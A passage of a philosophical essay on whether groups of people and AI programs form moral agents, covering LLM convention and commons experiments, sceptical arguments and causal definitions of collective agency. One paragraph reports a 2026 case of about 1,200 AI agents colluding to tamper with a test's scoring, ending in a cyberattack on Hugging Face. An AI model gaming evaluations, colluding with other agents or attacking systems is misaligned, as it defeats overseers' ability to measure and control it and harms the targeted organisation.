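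A committed minority's influence depends on its members' positions in the network as well as their number. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of up to 100,000 agents, using response probabilities that earlier work had extracted from four models. In networks of 10,000 where a few agents have many contacts, the median share needed to overturn a convention was 35 percent when the committed agents had the fewest contacts, 16 percent when they were placed at random, and 3 percent when they had the most. Who meets whom can also determine which convention wins. With GPT-4o's responses, "she" beat "he" in every run when all 10,000 agents could meet, but "he" won 95 percent of runs when each agent had four contacts.

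Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models' training data may have described such games, so the models may only be reproducing the known result. Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). Every model they asked about the prompt identified it as a game against a single opponent. The strategy that models recommend for that game is to stick with the first letter that works, which would stop a whole group from agreeing because different pairs start with different letters. A minority also could not overturn the result if the models were following a memorised script.

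The reply shows that the groups did not copy their outcome from a book. However, the members' readiness to coordinate came from their training rather than from the game. The interaction added a shared choice and sometimes a bias.

That also falls short of a moral norm. It doesn't matter to the agents which letter wins, and an agent that picks the wrong one loses 50 points but isn't blamed by the others. To get closer to morality, an experiment must tempt agents to take more than their share.

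### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim. In its best-known scenario, five copies of a language model catch fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but the fish population collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left.

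If everyone takes 10 tons a month, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so each agent can land 120 tons in a year. If everyone takes 12, the stock falls to 40 and recovers to 80, then falls to 20 and recovers to 40. In the third month only 8 tons are left for each agent, and the fishing ends with each having landed 32 tons in total.

Most models of the time emptied the lake almost at once. Across the fishery and two equivalent scenarios, the best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53 percent of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 percent and GPT-4-turbo in 40 percent, while most of the others never did. Among the better models, agents overused the resource by 22 percent more when they could not talk to each other. Models that had to choose a catch alone picked a sustainable one at most 30 percent of the time, which suggests that the restraint came partly from the group.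 The restraint was also fragile, as GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33 percent when a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit joined four established agents.

Piatti and colleagues also tested "universalization", the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. It lengthened survival by four months on average. But instead of having the agents ask this question themselves, the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory that gave the current safe limit and warned that the resource would shrink if everyone exceeded it. The agents may therefore have done better because they were given this calculation, rather than because of any moral reflection. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per setting. Large models sustained the fishery with or without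 the added sentence, while small ones failed without it. In mixed groups, stronger models could lead weaker ones to fish sustainably.

Newer models often do better, although the figures are hard to compare because the rules differ. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents drew on a shared pool of money for 12 rounds. When the agents were equals, GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o preserved the pool in all five of their runs. Agents in this game have little to gain by taking more, because they also share whatever is left. An agent that takes another $3 gains 1 point but loses 0.75.

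Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, made the fishery harsher by permanently removing any agent that could not cover its needs. He tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, but not the largest models of 2026. With plenty of fish, 21 of 40 groups lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. When the agents could also write laws as short programs, vote on them and live under the results, 30 of 40 groups did. The difference may be due to chance, since it is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons (*p* = 0.21). When the lake could not feed all five agents in a group, one of 40 groups with laws succeeded, and no group without laws did.

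### Whether such norms are moral

Cooperation inside a group can harm people outside it. Two pricing programs that both keep prices high are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, and their customers pay more as a result. Passaro and colleagues mention a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the scoring of a test they were taking. This effort ended in a successful cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

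A convention can be harmful even if nobody gains from it. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) replaced the letters with pairs of words from research on stereotypes, such as "man" and "woman". Interaction sometimes strengthened a model's initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. Llama, for instance, favoured "straight" over "gay" on its own, but groups of six or more moved towards "gay". The word game itself hurts no one, but the same process could lead a set of hospital programs to agree on whose records to open first, and their agreement would not be evidence that the order is fair.

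Another objection is that an agent that cooperates only because it benefits from doing so seems prudent rather than good. Gauthier can reply that this confuses the reason for having a disposition with the reason for an act. His constrained maximiser keeps her word even when she could cheat safely, so she gives something up. This reply works for partners who have something to offer, but not for those who can neither help nor retaliate. Gauthier accepts that a morality of mutual advantage leaves out animals and people too disabled to contribute. Patients who need an interpreter are in a similar position in the lending game, because the hospitals play it and the patients benefit only if their hospital happens to gain by serving them.

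Unequal power is therefore a better test of moral restraint than a game among equals. Borah made one of the four agents a "king", which moved last and could take everything that remained. GPT-5's groups failed in all five runs with a king, although they had survived all five with a "boss" that moved last but had the same limit as everyone else. GPT-4o's groups survived even with a king. Self-interest alone does not explain GPT-5's result, because the greed was unfair but also left the king worse off. With a king, the four agents together earned 185 points on average, less than the 231 that each had earned as an equal.

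Dispositions that change with the wording of a prompt are also weak evidence of moral character. Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would remove the voter from the group, and approval ranged from 2.5 to 91 percent depending on a single sentence of framing. Framing affects people too, but a person whose willingness to sacrifice herself varied that much would hardly seem to have a settled view.

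### The evolutionary pathway

Defenders of the view can answer that human morality also began with behaviour that was merely advantageous. If human morality is genuine despite that origin, the same origin cannot by itself disqualify a machine's. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, develops this reply into a proposal for producing artificial moral agents. He requires a moral agent to respond adequately to moral reasons and to be autonomous, so that its conduct does not simply trace back to someone else's decisions. In his view, most artificial systems cannot do both at once, because any sensitivity they have to moral reasons comes from their designers. Humans acquired both this sensitivity and their autonomy through evolution.

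Gudmunsen describes three stages. Bees help their hive and die defending it, but they cannot adapt to a new moral situation. Chimpanzees have emotions about how others behave, some grasp of what others want, and conflicting desires. He borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, in which a chimpanzee about to strip a leafy branch hesitates, looks away and stiffly holds out a small bunch to an ally. Humans also have concepts, which let them tell guilt from fear, state a rule, and follow it even when they feel no emotion. Gudmunsen thinks moral agency requires this third stage, so he counts neither bees nor chimpanzees as moral agents.

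Computer programs have evolved some precursors of moral norms. In Avida, a simulated world, small programs compete, reproduce and mutate. In an experiment Gudmunsen recounts, Clune and colleagues allowed mutations that made a program help others with similar code, to its own disadvantage. Programs with that kind of mutation outcompeted both those that helped nobody and those that helped everyone. Gudmunsen still ranks them below the simplest animal morality. They are also not autonomous, since the researchers decided what could mutate and built the environment to test one idea.

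He proposes a simulated world with its own simple physics and a changing environment, which its makers select at random and then leave alone. He thinks it has a good chance of producing something like chimpanzee morality and a smaller chance of producing human-level morality. Conceptual language has evolved only once on Earth, so nobody knows what conditions it needs. If moral organisms did appear, their morality would apply only to their own world. Researchers would have to find the part that responds to moral reasons and build a translator to describe human situations to it.

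Gudmunsen is too confident that cooperation will emerge. He writes that game theory proves cooperation adaptive wherever evolution operates, but in the lending game cooperators die out if they are too few or too easily fooled. They need help to get started, for example by meeting each other more often than they would by chance, as relatives do. More importantly, a shared origin removes an objection without establishing that any machine is moral. Bees and humans both come from natural selection, but on Gudmunsen's own account only humans are moral agents, so moral agency depends on which capacities have developed.

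By that measure, LLM agents are unusual because they can discuss guilt, fairness and rules, which belong to the last stage, without having passed through the first two. Gudmunsen's autonomy condition would probably exclude them, because they learned their moral vocabulary from human writing and their developers trained them to behave in certain ways. Children also learn morality from other people, but nobody designed their evolved nature. Under this condition, a designer who wanted to build a moral agent would have to accept whatever values the organisms evolved, because intervening to make them kind would undermine their autonomy.

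## The case that no such moral agent exists

Sceptics can accept nearly everything in the four accounts and still deny that a further moral agent ever arises. Some of their arguments apply to all groups and others only to machines, so a successful defence of the hospital board's moral agency may not extend to the scheduling program.

### Only individuals act

The philosopher Jan Narveson holds that only individual people can literally be responsible for anything. A hospital, for example, can buy a scanner only if people sign the order, transfer the money and unlock the loading bay. Individualists conclude that if the hospital's act is the sum of these people's acts, its guilt is the sum of their guilt.

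The conclusion does not follow. A woman's walk to the kitchen consists of events in her nerves and muscles, but nobody holds her muscles responsible for where she goes. Theorists of group agency accept that a group depends on its members for everything it does, but deny that statements about the members can replace every statement about the group. They cite the discursive dilemma and cases like the airline that would have dropped its route even with a different staff.

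Individualists have a better argument, which is that a board's members, unlike a person's muscles, are themselves moral agents. We lose nothing by leaving muscles out when we assign blame, but each board member already answers for her own vote. Suppose three members vote to close a clinic that patients need. One took a bribe, one never read the papers and one made an honest mistake. We can blame the first for corruption and the second for negligence, and excuse the third. Blaming the board as well then seems to count the same wrongs twice.

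The individualist may be right about this case. The board might still owe the patients compensation after all three members have resigned, but their innocent successors can take on that debt without being guilty. To answer the argument, theorists of group agency need cases in which the group's wrong is greater than the correct sum of its members' faults.

They could also question whether individuals are as unified as the argument assumes. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), David Hume thought that a person is related to her experiences as a republic is to its citizens, and persists in no deeper sense than a group does. The entry infers that an individual can be accountable in much the same sense as a collective. But someone who accepts Hume's view might just as well conclude that neither is accountable.

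The same entry describes a danger that makes individualism attractive. During the partition of India, when some Muslims persecuted Hindus in one part of the country, some Hindus took revenge on Muslims elsewhere, as if the whole religion had committed the crime. Theorists of group agency can condemn this as firmly as Narveson does. A religious population has no procedure for making decisions, so it isn't a group agent. Even when a group is an agent, its guilt doesn't automatically pass to every member.

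### No mind of its own

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma breaks the knowledge of right and wrong into several abilities. A moral agent must have concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and grasp basic principles, such as not hurting people who have done nothing to deserve it. It must also notice the facts that make a principle relevant, such as a loaded gun pointing at somebody's head. Himma does not list consciousness among these abilities, but he finds it reasonable to think that they presuppose it. He adds that it is rational to praise or censure only beings that can feel things like pride and shame.

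This would exclude the hospital as well as its programs. The staff have feelings, but the hospital has none of its own unless, as Collins proposes, a member's remorse can count as the hospital's.

In *Computer systems*, Johnson adds that one of the mental states that cause the body to move must be an intention to act, and that the movement must affect somebody whom it can help or harm. A computer that switches off a life-support machine fails only the condition about mental states. Johnson argues that it has no mental states, and that even if we called its internal states mental, they would not include an intention to act, because such intentions arise from freedom.

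Johnson does not think computers are morally neutral. Unlike a falling rock, a computer has a purpose, which its designers give it and which helps to shape what people do with it. She wants moral evaluation to cover the designer, the computer and the user together. This resembles the case for hybrid agents, but for Johnson the computer remains a component of human action. Treating it as an actor requires separating it in thought from the people and practices that give it a function. Floridi's choice of a level of abstraction can separate it in this way, so she rejects such levels as irrelevant to moral agency.

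Semler replies to the demand for consciousness by examining the capacities one at a time. A person can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything, or want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any longing. A being that had never felt pain could still know that people try to avoid it and that causing it is bad, and Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations. If it helps a stranger because helping is right, and would have acted differently had the reasons been different, it responds to moral reasons whether or not it feels moved by them.

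But the people in these examples are all conscious. A sceptic could say that an unfelt state counts as a belief only because the person who has it can also bring it to mind and feel convinced of it. Semler's argument does not rule this out, though it leaves the sceptic to explain what feeling would add to a being that already makes sound moral judgements and acts on them.

Himma's point about praise and censure needs a separate answer, because a being might judge well and still be a pointless target for blame. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, observes that people boycott a company that dumps sewage in a river even though they know the company feels nothing. He adds that consciousness is not sufficient for responsibility, since small children are conscious but not morally responsible. The boycott is weaker evidence than he suggests, because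 it works through managers and owners who mind losing money. If a company consisted entirely of programs, there might be nobody for a boycott to affect.

Behdadi and Munthe note that Johnson ties freedom to a "mysterious" non-deterministic side of human behaviour, and they suggest that engineers might build something similar into a machine. A random number generator would not be enough. Courtenage compares a machine with a person who lets a die decide between two actions. The person chose to roll the die and follow the result, whereas the designers made that choice for the machine. If freedom means acting on one's own reasons, it matters where those reasons come from.

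### Values that somebody else put there

Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that robots might not be responsible even if they had consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own values, because it matters how an agent acquired its values. Their argument avoids engineers' usual reply that the next generation of machines will have whatever capacity a philosopher says is missing.

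The argument relies on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works on philosophy twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers who replace Beth's competing values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant respect.

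On Mele's account, a value is not authentically an agent's own if she is compelled to have it and did not arrange the compulsion herself. She is compelled only if she cannot shed the value or greatly weaken it. She can be compelled even if she never had different values. Mele imagines a devil who creates somebody with such values already in place. Hakli and Mäkelä think that robots are in this position, because engineers give them basic values that they cannot shed. They conclude that a robot is not responsible for actions that stem from those values.

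Robots can also learn, but this does not make them moral agents, because a robot without an objective would not act or learn. Its programmers have to supply something like a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the robot learns to maximise its score. Suppose the scheduling program earns a point for every hour a room is occupied. It may learn that offering early slots to patients who live nearby keeps the rooms full. Nobody wrote that rule, but the program adopted it because it keeps the rooms full, and it cannot evaluate whether full rooms are worth having.

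This assumes that the program values whatever its designers rewarded. Rewards shape a program during training, but the finished program does not have to aim at them. It might prefer short appointments because these happened to fill the rooms while it was learning. Neither the designers nor the program would then have chosen that value, and Hakli and Mäkelä say that compulsion can occur without an agent causing it.

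That last point may also count against people, since most of us cannot stop caring whether we are in pain or whether our children survive, and we never chose to care. List compares the designers of a machine to parents, who also shape a being that goes on to make its own choices. Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate this kind of reply and answer that what matters is how outside influences determine someone's character, not whether they do. They describe a boy who absorbs the values of his tyrannical father, a soldier, and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he grows uneasy, examines his life and becomes a peace activist. He was able to shed his father's values, and Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that one could tell such a story about a robot.

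The story supports them less than they think. The son rejects his father's values because the killing troubles him, and he presumably did not choose to be troubled by it. If he is responsible despite relying on some values he cannot shed, a robot that could revise most of its values in light of a few fixed ones could be responsible too. The argument then excludes the scheduling program, which cannot question its goal, but not every machine that somebody could design.

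Philosophers of free will call similar examples "design cases". In one of Mele's cases, a goddess assembles a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will perform a particular act thirty years later. Some philosophers reply that Ernie is as responsible as a man who came from an identical egg by chance, since the two reason in the same way. In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues that a designed agent can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories restrict the kinds of design much more than others. His earlier proposal, to let moral organisms evolve without interference, would satisfy an unusually strict theory.

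### Design as manipulation

Courtenage also compares design with manipulation, but he distinguishes limiting what an agent can do from controlling what it wants. Suppose X allows Y to do only things that will hurt Z, such as ruining Z's reputation or emptying Z's bank account. If Y truly wants to do what he does, he is responsible for it. Now suppose X secretly alters Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything else. Y acts on his own desires, but X put them there, so Y is not responsible. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this kind of manipulation *covert nonconstraining control*.

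Courtenage argues that a machine is permanently in Y's second situation. A program that classifies faces as honest or lying cannot introduce a category for faces it likes, or stop work because it disagrees with the method. Letting it rewrite its own code would not free it, because it would judge each revision by standards that come from the original design. (People also revise their values by standards that they got from somewhere, so this argument proves too much unless the designer's influence is much stronger than a parent's.)

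Courtenage concedes that a design might be weak enough to leave room for responsibility, as when a robot is given only the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself and is left to learn how. He does not say how weak the design would have to be. How far the robot could come to doubt its goal seems a better measure than how general the goal is, because even this general goal is as firmly implanted as the classifier's interest in lies.

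### Groups under their members' control

Founders design a company by choosing its purpose, writing its rules and deciding who may change them. If being designed excuses every robot from moral responsibility, it may also excuse every company.

Hakli and Mäkelä accept this result for groups, but for a different reason. They grant that a group's attitudes can diverge from those of its members, but point out that the members want this. People who set up a release committee want it to follow its rule even when most of them would prefer another outcome, so they design it to allow that divergence. The members also supply the purpose by which the group judges everything else. The group can act only through its members, and each member keeps control over her own contribution. Such an agent is subordinate to its members, so Hakli and Mäkelä think it unfair to hold it responsible in its own right.

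The argument works best for a small group whose founders still run it. In an old company, none of the present members chose its purpose, and an employee who refuses to carry out a decision may simply be replaced by somebody who will. Although each member controls her own actions, the members together may not control what the company does.

Courtenage draws the opposite conclusion from the same dependence on members. A company's will includes the wills of its human members, whom its founders did not design. Its board can adopt an environmental policy because the directors have come to care about rivers. A machine has users and developers but does not consist of them, so their freedom is not part of its will. He holds that manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total, and that a company is only partly manipulated.

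Groups with machine members can meet this standard too easily. On the release committee with one doctor and two copies of an AI reviewer, the doctor is free but never affects the outcome. If one free member is enough, the committee is responsible for decisions that no free person influenced. Courtenage would need to add that human members must be able to change what the group does, which is close to what Storrs-Fox requires of mixed groups.

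Hakli and Mäkelä's later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, extends their case to combinations of people and machines. Christian Neuhäuser had suggested that a machine could carry some of the responsibility as a relatively autonomous part of a hybrid. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partially responsible either. This is plausible. A satnav is not the kind of being that one can blame, so it cannot bear even a tenth of the blame for an accident.

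The conditional claim concerns the machine's share and leaves open whether the whole could be responsible. The paper also rejects that possibility, but the argument from members' control is hard to extend to this case because it assumes that a group acts only through the intentional acts of its human members. That assumption is false if one hospital program orders blood products and another approves the order. Hakli and Mäkelä themselves observe that robots, unlike human groups, come to act without continuous human control. A sceptic about such a hospital has to rely instead on the claim that the programs' values came from engineers, which excludes fewer machines than it first seemed to.

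### Moral factors instead of moral agents

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, thinks people who call artefacts moral agents have noticed something true but described it badly. The sociologist Bruno Latour pointed out that a police officer, a road sign and a speed bump can all enforce the same rule about driving slowly. In an early paper, Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson called a speed bump an agent because it is directed at cars and has the function of slowing them down. Brey replies that the designers and traffic planners intend the cars to slow down, while the speed bump has no intentions. Calling it an agent blurs the difference between explaining an event by its causes and explaining an action by someone's reasons.

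He proposes *structural ethics*, the study of whole arrangements of people and things, alongside the usual ethics of individual conduct. Its tasks are to analyse how an arrangement produces good or bad results, evaluate it, and recommend changes. For example, to find out whether a security camera system protects privacy, one would examine the software, the operators' training and rules, and who can enter the room where the screens are.

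Brey's moral factors can be positive or negative, intentional or accidental, and can affect either outcomes directly or how people behave. In the hospital, the scheduling rule is a negative, accidental factor that affects outcomes. An on-screen reminder for doctors to book an interpreter early would be a positive, intentional factor that affects behaviour. These labels help show where one could intervene.

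Describing the queue and most of Floridi's examples does not seem to require any further agents, but that does not prove that none exist. Brey counts organisations among the components of a network, and his argument against treating artefacts as moral agents does not show that a hospital board lacks reasons of its own.

His account of what makes moral agents special also supports an exception. He wrote that we can argue with a person but can only install, alter or remove a speed bump. People can also argue with a board, by writing to it or appearing at its meetings, and it sometimes changes its decision. They can now argue with language models too. Brey accepted that some future machines might deliberate about moral questions and explain their decisions, but he suggested calling them "quasi-moral agents" because they would still lack free will and the capacity to feel praise or blame. So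 for these machines, his proposal depends on the arguments about mind and freedom.

### Responsibility in the wrong place

Toni Erskine, a scholar of international politics, accepts that institutions such as states can be moral agents, but warns that treating present AI systems as moral agents could misplace responsibility. An officer who approves an air strike on a program's recommendation may feel that the program decided. If others agree, they will blame the program, which cannot bear responsibility, and the officer will take less care next time. In the worst case, according to Aku Visala, manufacturers, users and programmers all escape responsibility because the system is considered responsible for itself.

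Erskine's warning is a good reason to be careful about what we say, but it is not evidence that machines lack moral agency, because a true belief can have bad effects. Blaming one agent also doesn't have to excuse another. A general who gives a criminal order and the soldier who carries it out can both be guilty. The warning is strongest where a false belief is convenient, and a company that sells an "autonomous" product has an obvious interest in letting customers think the product makes its own mistakes.

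Her opponents sometimes make a similar error in the other direction by arguing that if a hospital harms patients and none of its staff is sufficiently to blame, the hospital or its programs must be to blame. But harm can occur without anyone being to blame, even if the victims need a culprit, as when an earthquake destroys a village.

### Asking which practices should include machines

Behdadi and Munthe think that the debate about machine moral agency has become unproductive, because its participants use the same words for different things and because even settling it would not determine what a hospital should do with its programs. They propose asking how far machines should take part in practices that normally presuppose moral agency, such as sharing decisions, giving reasons and holding one another responsible. This question would replace those of what moral agency is and whether machines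 have it.

For the release committee, this means asking whether the AI reviewer should have a vote, whether it must explain that vote, who can overrule it and what happens after a mistake. The answers depend on how valuable its work is, how much harm it could do, and how working with it affects the way people treat each other. Behdadi and Munthe suggest that it may be best to give very advanced machines responsibility gradually, as adults do with children. A hospital could begin with a reviewer that only comments, and let it vote on minor updates once its record justified it.

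This lets people who disagree about consciousness or free will still agree on a lot. Himma and Semler could both support a rule that the reviewer must give reasons and that a named doctor must be able to stop a release. They could also agree that nobody may use the reviewer's vote as an excuse, which would address much of Erskine's concern.

Behdadi and Munthe recommend treating some things as moral agents when they are not over excluding a real one. If Erskine is right, wrongly treating a machine as a moral agent also harms people, so one has to know roughly how likely each mistake is, which depends on what the machine is like. Behdadi and Munthe also describe a *demarcation problem*. Any standard that keeps machines out of a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, and any standard that admits all those people may also admit machines that don't belong.

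Usefulness alone cannot be the standard for holding something responsible. It would be unfair to treat toddlers as fully guilty even if blaming them made them behave better, and Behdadi and Munthe acknowledge that a purely social justification for blame raises this problem. *Engineering responsibility* (2022) identifies another problem. On some theories, our practices of holding one another responsible partly determine who is a responsible agent. If so, engineers may be able to turn machines into responsible agents by building them to fit smoothly into those practices. A company could design a program to apologise well, and each time someone accepted an apology from it, that would help to make the program, rather than the company, the one that owed the apology.

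Anyone who takes the normative approach must also decide whom a practice should address. Patients who want an explanation for their long waits could write to the doctors, to the suppliers of the two programs or to the hospital. Behdadi and Munthe ask how to treat a machine we have already identified, but in a system of many people and programs we must first decide whether to deal with each of them separately or with the system as a whole.

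## How to tell whether many agents form one

Patients who want an explanation for their long waits need to know whether the hospital is an agent they can address or only a place where many agents work. Each account so far has its own test. Theorists of group agency look for representations, goals and the capacity to act on them, while theorists of hybrid agents look for aligned goals and constant mutual adjustment. Another test is whether treating the group as one agent helps to predict what it does, regardless of what is inside it.

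### Predicting a group from its goals

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, one reasons from what a thing is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict this way when an alarm clock will ring, just by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. An economist takes this stance towards a group when predicting that an airline will drop an unprofitable route.

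Dennett holds that something really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in many situations. He denies that this makes belief depend on the observer, because people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. He discusses Martians who are such good physicists that they can calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares, without needing to think of him as wanting anything. Dennett argues that they would still miss a real pattern, because countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. The same argument can be made for groups such as the airline, which would have dropped its route even with different employees.

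The intentional stance can also correctly predict the behaviour of things that are not agents. If we assume that the lectern in a lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, we will predict that it stays where it is, and it does. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because we already knew it would not move and merely chose beliefs and desires to fit. A test for group agency needs some way to exclude such cases.

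### Evidence of agency or agency itself

List accepts successful prediction from the intentional stance as good evidence that a group is an agent, but denies that this predictability is what makes it one. He holds that the group must actually have the states his definition requires.

The two views can lead to different conclusions about a shell company that owns the hospital's car park. Its two directors sign whatever a lawyer sends them and keep no records of their own. Supposing that the company knows the tax law and wants to pay as little as possible predicts its behaviour very well, so by Dennett's criterion it may well be an agent. List's definition also depends on where the knowledge and the goal are, and both seem to belong to the lawyer. Strohmaier also rejects interpretivism, the view that a group's attitudes are a matter of how well one can interpret it. He uses a counterexample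 to argue for functionalism, the view that those attitudes depend on the roles that states play inside the group.

A record of past behaviour may not show whether a group forms a single agent. Two hospitals might make the same decisions for years, one because its board weighs the evidence and the other because it copies the first. To tell them apart, an observer could change the second hospital's circumstances, for instance by giving it different patients, and see whether its decisions change to suit them.

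### What a system would have done

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea by defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A thermostat is not an agent by itself, because if somebody replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in cold rooms. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

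*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends this approach to groups. It starts from a *causal game*, a diagram of who decides what, which chance events follow and what each decision-maker gains, with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable in the diagram has a *mechanism*, the rule that determines how it depends on its causes. If a hospital program reminds patients by text or telephone, its decision is "text" or "call", and the mechanism is the policy by which it chooses. Mechanisms can affect one another. For example, if patients begin to ignore texts, the program may adopt a new policy.

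On this definition, a mechanism is an agent if it responds rationally to some utility function whatever the other mechanisms are. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. Responding rationally normally means following a policy that yields the highest expected number under the circumstances, which game theorists call a best response.

Without a further restriction, everything counts as an agent. If the utility is 5 whatever happens, every policy achieves the maximum, so even a lectern is perfectly rational. This description can't be proved wrong, because it makes no predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if it would behave differently in at least two contexts, where a context is a setting of all the other mechanisms. This excludes lecterns and rocks, but not a program that switches to a new policy whenever somebody changes the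 colour of its screen, because under a constant utility the new policy is as good as any other. So the definition also has to rule out constant utilities, or aimless changes in behaviour will count as pursuing a goal.

To get from members to a group, Jørgensen and colleagues compare two models of the same system. The low-level model includes every member, while the high-level model can contain a single decision-maker in their place. A translation links the two and covers both outcomes and *interventions*, which are changes that somebody makes to the mechanisms. One can then reach a prediction by two routes:

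1. Make a change in the low-level model, let the members respond, and translate the outcome.
2. Translate the change, and let the single decision-maker respond to it in the high-level model.

If both routes give the same result with no changes and for every change the translation covers, the high-level model is a valid *causal abstraction* of the low-level one. It is a *strong* abstraction if every change to the high-level mechanisms also corresponds to some possible change at the lower level. The members form a collective agent if the single decision-maker in a valid high-level model meets the definition of an agent. They remain agents in the low-level model, so the system can be both many agents and one.

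### An agent made of an actor and a critic

Actor-critic systems are a common design in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic's utility depends only on how accurate its predictions are, and the actor's utility is the critic's prediction, so neither has the reward itself as its utility.

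Suppose the hospital's reminder program works this way, with a reward of 1 for each patient who gets treatment the same day. After a text, 60 percent of patients arrive on time, and after a call, 90 percent do. Of those who arrive on time, 80 percent get treatment that day, compared with 30 percent of the rest. An accurate critic predicts

- 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60 for a text, and
- 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 for a call.

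The actor therefore calls. If patients stop answering unknown numbers and only 40 percent of those called arrive on time, the prediction for calls falls to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50, and the actor switches to texts. A single agent trying to get as many patients as possible treated the same day would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for every set of probabilities in a model of this form, so it is valid to describe the pair as a single agent that maximises the reward.

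The proof solves a puzzle about incentives. Applying a standard method for reading incentives off a diagram to the actor and the critic separately suggests that neither has any incentive to influence whether patients arrive on time. Describing them as one agent shows that the system as a whole does have this incentive. Kenton and colleagues had suggested the one-agent description but had not argued for why it was legitimate.

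The result depends on the critic predicting correctly even for actions the actor does not take. The critic's utility does not require this, because it depends only on the prediction for the chosen action. Suppose, in the original situation, that the critic wrongly predicts 0.50 for calls. The actor then sends texts, the critic's prediction of 0.60 for texts is accurate, and neither can do better by changing alone. The pair earns 0.60 when it could earn 0.75, so it no longer maximises the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this problem by building a critic that predicts correctly for both actions. Their one-agent description also doesn't cover tampering with the critic, because tampering has no counterpart in the high-level model.

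Even a shared goal does not guarantee a collective agent. In an example adapted from Jørgensen and colleagues, two hospital programs exchange records in either an old or a new format. Each gains 2 points if both use the new format, 1 if both use the old one, and nothing if their formats differ. Once both use the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so they may keep using it. A single agent in charge of both programs would always choose the new format. The two programs therefore do not form one agent when each chooses its best response to what the other is doing. If each instead assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, both would use the new format and the pair would count as one agent. By this test, the goal alignment that theorists of hybrid agents require is not enough, because how the members reason about each other also matters.

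### When the parts never adjust

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result about when a collective agent cannot emerge. Their Proposition 16 concerns a group that appears as a single decision-maker in a strong abstraction, and it has two conditions:

- **Independent mechanisms.** Each member's rule stays the same however the other mechanisms change.
- **No lost inputs.** Whenever the inputs to the group's decision differ in the low-level model, they also differ in the high-level model. (Mathematically, the translation of these inputs is injective.)

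If both conditions hold, the group is at most a trivial agent. This means a group cannot adjust its rules to the context if none of its parts ever do.

A member that follows a fixed rule can still react to events. The hospital's triage program ranks a heart attack above a sprained ankle, but it may apply the same rule every day, even if the consequences change.

The proof compares any two contexts. Because the abstraction is strong, each context corresponds to a possible change to the low-level model. The members keep the same rules under either change, so they respond to any given input in the same way. Because the translation loses no inputs, the high-level decision-maker also responds to each input in the same way in both contexts. Since these could be any two contexts, it never adapts.

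The condition about inputs keeps us from mistaking a change in a system's inputs for a change in how it decides. Suppose the hospital's programs always admit people with chest pain at once and make people with sprains wait, but the high-level model records both as "a patient". If a larger share of patients have chest pain in winter, the hospital will seem to have decided to admit patients faster, even though its rules have not changed.

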